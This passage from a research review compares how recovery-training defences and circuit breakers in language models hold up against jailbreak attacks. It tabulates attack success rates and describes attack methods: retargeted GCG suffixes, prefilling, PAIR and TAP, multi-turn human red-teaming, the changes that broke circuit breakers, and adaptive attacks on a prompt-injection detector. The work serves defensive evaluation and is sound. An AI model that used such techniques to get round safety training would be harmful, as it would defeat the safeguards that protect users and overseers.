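Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues also trained RECAP without its prefills, leaving only reinforcement learning on final answers. When tested with prefilling, Qwen3-8B trained this way gave 99.8% safe answers, slightly more than with the training prefills. On Qwen-14B, removing the training prefills lowered the share from 99.0% to 92.7%. Both gaps are much smaller than those Peng and colleagues found between ordinary RL and RECAP. The test may have been easier, since the test prefills had a fixed opening followed by only 100 generated tokens. The training prefills did increase safety-aware reasoning, from 51.8%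 to 57.8% on Qwen3-8B and from 53.7% to 70.9% on Qwen-14B.

RECAP and SARA both did much worse against H-CoT, an attack that was designed to hijack a model's safety reasoning and that neither method had used in training. After RECAP training, H-CoT got unsafe answers to 50% of requests with Qwen3-8B and 44% with Qwen-14B. After SARA training, the rates were 48% and 44%. Without either method, the rate was 84% for both models.

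## How much robustness remains, and how far the measurements can be trusted

Recovery training lowers the success rate of most standard attacks, but researchers have rarely tested it against retargeted suffix attacks. Most of the figures also come from the defence's developers or from researchers comparing it with their own defences.

Two further studies add to these figures. In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer form of recovery training in which the model learns to interrupt a harmful answer with a marker token, criticize what it has written and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards safe answers, with a bonus when the criticism leads to one and a penalty when it doesn't. For comparison, they also trained models with safety recovery examples. Li, Han and colleagues tested DeRTa and circuit breakers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks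 Yet*, a study for the data company Scale AI.

The table collects results for GCG and its retargeted versions. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Training and model | Tester | Retargeted? | Budget | Judge | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Llama-2-7B | Qi and colleagues | No | Ten runs, best three averaged | GPT-4, top score only | 65.6% → 19.0% |
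| Recovery examples, Llama-2-7B | Zhang, Estornell and colleagues | No | – | Refusal detection | 72.0% → 34.0% |
| Recovery examples, Gemma-2-9B | Zhang, Estornell and colleagues | No | – | Refusal detection | 56.0% → 18.0% |
| Recovery examples, Llama-3.1-8B | Ma and colleagues | No | – | HarmBench's judge and GPT-OSS-120B | 21.6% → 16.6% |
| Recovery examples, Qwen2.5-7B | Ma and colleagues | No | – | HarmBench's judge and GPT-OSS-120B | 59.2% → 16.5% |
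| Recovery examples, any model | Nobody | Yes | – | – | No published test |
| DeRTa, Llama-3-8B | Yuan and colleagues | No | – | People | 32.0% → 2.0% |
| DeRTa, Llama-3-8B | Li, Han and colleagues | No | HarmBench defaults | GPT-4o and people | – → 35.0% |
| DeRTa, any model | Nobody | Yes | – | – | No published test |
| Backtracking, Llama-3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | No | GCG defaults | Llama Guard 2 | 62.5% → 16.5% |
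| Backtracking, Llama-3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Up to one GPU-hour per request | Llama Guard 2 | 73.0% → 21.0% |
| Backtracking, Gemma-2-2B | Zhang and colleagues | No | GCG defaults | Llama Guard 2 | 77.0% → 32.0% |
| Backtracking, Gemma-2-2B | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Up to one GPU-hour per request | Llama Guard 2 | 82.0% → 27.5% |
| Backtracking with feedback | Sel and colleagues | No | – | – | 65.6% (doubtful) → 4.7% |
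| Backtracking with feedback | Sel and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – → 4.7% |
| REFLECTOR, Llama-3.1-8B | Ma and colleagues | No | – | HarmBench's judge and GPT-OSS-120B | 21.6% → 5.8% |
| REFLECTOR, Qwen2.5-7B | Ma and colleagues | No | – | HarmBench's judge and GPT-OSS-120B | 59.2% → 4.0% |
| REFLECTOR, any model | Nobody | Yes | – | – | No published test |
| RECAP, Llama-8B | Peng and colleagues | No | – | – | 69.8% → 11.9% |
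| RECAP, any model | Nobody | Yes | – | – | No published test |

Only the two backtracking methods have been tested against a retargeted suffix attack, and in both cases the method's own developers ran the test. Researchers have tested models trained on safety recovery examples against other adaptive attacks, including deep prefills and Rank-Assisted Prefilling, which succeeded far more often than plain prefills did.

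Reported success rates differ even for plain GCG. Three teams attacked Llama-2 models trained with safety recovery examples and got success rates of 1.6% (in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*), 19.0% and 34.0%. For DeRTa on Llama-3-8B, the developers reported 2.0% and Scale AI reported 35.0%.

### Readable prompts on recovery-trained models

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also ran AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, three attacks that produce readable prompts. In PAIR and TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request until the target complies. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

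| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 72% | 58% | 18% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | Recovery examples | 34% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 56% | 92% | 70% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recovery examples | 18% | 94% | 60% | 78% |

Recovery training helped Llama-2 against all four attacks. On Gemma-2, it helped a lot against GCG but had no effect on AutoDAN. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 92% to 94% on one benchmark, a difference of one request, and was 76% both with and without the training on 100 JailbreakBench requests. The success rates of PAIR and TAP fell by 9 to 12 points across the two benchmarks.

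The Gemma result resembles one from Yuan and colleagues, who found that training only on refusals after harmful prefixes did nothing against requests disguised as code. A model can recover only if it recognizes that its answer has become harmful, and a readable prompt can make the answer look legitimate. It is less clear why Llama-2 did so much better. Recovery training also made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests, so some of its gain may come from general caution.

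Ma and colleagues got a different result with the same kind of training. On Qwen2.5-7B, safety recovery examples cut AutoDAN's success rate from 47.1% to 8.2% and PAIR's from 56.5% to 15.8%. But the two studies also disagree about models with no added defence:

| Undefended model | Attack | Zhang, Estornell and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 28.0% | 21.6% |
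| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 90.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 94.0% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 86.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN | 100.0% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 98.0% | 56.5% |

Both teams took their requests from AdvBench, yet AutoDAN's success rate on the same Llama model was 90.0% in one study and 5.3% in the other. That gap is larger than the effect of most defences. Part of it probably comes from how the teams judged success, since Zhang, Estornell and colleagues checked for refusals and Ma and colleagues checked for harmful content. The attacks may also have had different budgets or starting prompts. A success rate from one study is therefore weak evidence about a defence tested in the other.

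### Human attackers

In a study by Li, Han and colleagues, experienced red teamers tried to jailbreak defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. They could hold a conversation of any length but could not prefill answers or see inside the model. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried each request. An attack counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it successful. The table gives success rates on 240 HarmBench requests.

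| Attack | DeRTa | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.0% | 2.9% |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 68.3% | 8.3% |
| People | 87.9% | 51.7% |

None of the six automated attacks was retargeted, and all used HarmBench's default settings. At least one of them still succeeded against DeRTa on more than two thirds of the requests. Lenient judging probably doesn't explain this, because people confirmed every success. The choice of requests may matter, since some came with supporting text for the model to use. The weights may also differ between studies, as Li, Han and colleagues describe applying all the defences to the instruction-tuned Llama 3, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained the base model. Li, Han and colleagues report no results for an undefended Llama, so their study doesn't show how much DeRTa helped.

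About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. In a survey afterwards, one red teamer found DeRTa easier than circuit breakers because they could talk the model back into helping after it began to refuse. With circuit breakers, the output turned to gibberish and the attacker had to go back to an earlier point in the conversation. This is one person's impression, but it points to a limit of recovery training, because the attacker can send another message after a refusal ends the answer.

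Newer training may resist multi-turn attacks better. Ma and colleagues report that REFLECTOR cut the success rate of ActorAttack, an automated multi-turn attack, from 79% to 9%. They did not test REFLECTOR against human attackers.

### Why a low success rate may reflect a weak attack

An attack can fail because no input of the permitted kind would work, or because the search didn't find one that would. For each request $x$, let $e_x$ be 1 if a working input exists and 0 if not, and let $f_x$ be the probability that the search finds one when it exists. With perfect judging, the expected success rate over $N$ requests is

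$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x e_x f_x$$

A defence can lower the measured attack success rate by removing inputs that work or by making them harder to find. We can't tell from the rate alone which has happened, but a better search can undo only the second effect. The measured rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of requests that an attacker could break.

Circuit breakers show how far below the true share a measurement can fall. Their developers had tested them with an embedding attack, which optimizes the vectors that represent the input instead of choosing real tokens. This makes the search much easier, because vectors can change by small amounts. They reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% on both models with three changes:

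- They used an optimizer that follows only the sign of each gradient component, because the original one was very sensitive to its step size.
- They started from a sentence telling the model to comply, instead of a row of "x" tokens. With the old start, the models wrote the target string and then went on writing "x".
- They generated an answer every five steps and counted a request as broken if any of the 20 answers was harmful.

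The new optimizer and starting text raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and counting any success among 20 answers raised them to 100%. The researchers did no further tuning. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so these results can't show how much the defence helps against weaker attackers. They do show that the original figures depended more on the attack than on the defence.

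In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against circuit breakers, the success rate on HarmBench was 100%. Their method used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreak prompts, scoring each prompt by how well it worked.

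None of the 12 defences uses recovery training, and ten of the tests concern prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document or web page takes over a model's task. The overall figure is therefore only indirect evidence about recovery training, though the circuit-breaker result is more direct. Attacks can succeed more often when they are designed for a specific defence. MELON, another of the defences tested, looks for prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different task. A general search beat it 76% of the time, and a search designed using knowledge of how MELON works beat it 95% of the time.

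Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommend methods that write and revise whole prompts. Adding a recovery penalty to GCG's loss fixes the objective but keeps the gradient-based search they consider unreliable. Training an attacker model on a judge's score would penalize recovery without a special term, as REINFORCE does, and the attacker could also write readable prompts. No published study has tested such an attacker against a model with recovery training.

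### Attacks that never faced the defence

A search can have the wrong objective even when it runs against the defended model. It can also run on a different model, as in Kumar, Smith and Yadav's *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). They trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. This method is not recovery training but has a similar aim, and it made harmful text much less likely between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

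The GCG suffixes were optimized on the original chat models and then applied to the newly trained ones. On Yi-1.5-9B, they succeeded 16.4% of the time after ordinary training and 2.7% of the time after training with the new ordering. These rates therefore measure how well suffixes transfer from the original models.

Kumar and colleagues also ran three attacks that searched against each trained model. One, a random search, succeeded on 38.3% of requests to Yi with ordinary training and 5.8% with the new ordering. This is better evidence, but the test had only 40 requests, and the search tried 1,280 candidates per request, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. The search also used an affirmative target. They call the results a lower limit on what a larger search would achieve.

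Sel and colleagues did change the objective. They tested their own models, which delete a chosen number of tokens, with the adaptive attack on backtracking. It succeeded 4.7% of the time on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. Both rates were identical to those of plain GCG.

Another of their experiments suggests that the suffixes failed to suppress the backtracking tokens, not that the training left nothing to suppress. When the researchers blocked those tokens during generation, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for a model trained without backtracking. A suffix that kept the tokens from appearing should therefore have had some effect.

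The penalty is also harder to apply to these models. The original attack suppressed a single RESET token, but these models have separate tokens for different kinds of violation and for different numbers of tokens to delete. Sel and colleagues do not report a search budget or a reset rate for this test, so it is hard to tell whether the result reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.

REFLECTOR depends much less on its special token. Ma and colleagues blocked its marker during generation and tested the model with DRA, an attack that hides the request in a word puzzle. The attack's success rate rose only from 7.7% to 9.2%, so the model can evidently recover in ordinary words. They describe the test as simulating an attacker who penalizes the marker, but such an attacker would also search for a prompt that prevents the recovery itself, and the test doesn't include that search.

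### How the judge changes the result

The table shows how two methods would probably classify four answers to the placeholder request "Tell me how to do X". The methods are Qi and colleagues' top-score rule and the 50-token search for refusal phrases that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used for deep prefills.

| Answer | Top harm score | No refusal phrase within 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gives complete instructions | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
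| Gives one step, then refuses after 60 tokens | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
| Refuses, then gives complete instructions | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| Changes the subject without refusing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |

The rules agree only on the complete harmful answer.

Judges that look for harm also make mistakes, both flagging answers that aren't harmful and missing ones that are. In the Scale AI study, GPT-4o flagged 630 answers from automated attacks as harmful, and human reviewers rejected 166 of them. Many of the rejected answers addressed only part of the request or contained harmful text unrelated to it. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite bias in the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels on 186 of 200 answers. In 13 of its 14 errors, it labeled a harmful answer safe. Because the biases differ, no single correction would make results from different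 judges comparable.

Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because an optimized attack can exploit a judge's mistakes. Researchers testing recovery-trained models could do the same for at least a sample of answers, recording separately whether each contained usable harmful content and whether it ended in a refusal.

### What a higher attack cost is worth

Defenders can reasonably argue that a defence doesn't need to stop every attack to be useful. If each attempt takes an amount of compute $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $c/p$ per success on average. Qi and colleagues reduced GCG's success rate from 65.6% to 19.0%, which by this measure multiplies the compute needed per success by about 3.5.

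Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. They give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they do not regard a few days of GPU time as real security. That standard is sensible for a determined, well-funded attacker. But an operator trying to discourage casual misuse may still benefit if an attack takes three times as much computing power, particularly if repeated failures give the operator a chance to notice and block the account.

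The strongest attacks also require access that most people don't have. GCG needs gradients, and an embedding attack needs to insert vectors that no chat interface accepts. Schwinn and Geisler concede that their attack is unrealistic for proprietary models and mostly relevant to open-weight ones. But anyone who has the weights can usually fine-tune the refusals away, so resisting an unrestricted white-box attack would not make an open-weight model safe.

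These replies are weaker when an easier attack is available. An attacker needs only the easiest method that works, so making GCG harder doesn't help much if a conversation is enough. In the Scale AI test, successful attacks on DeRTa took an average of 12.6 minutes and required only a chat window. The red teamers were experienced, and Li, Han and colleagues note that human testing costs far more than running automated attacks on hundreds of requests. But a real attacker may want the answer to only one request, and can spend longer than 30 minutes on it.
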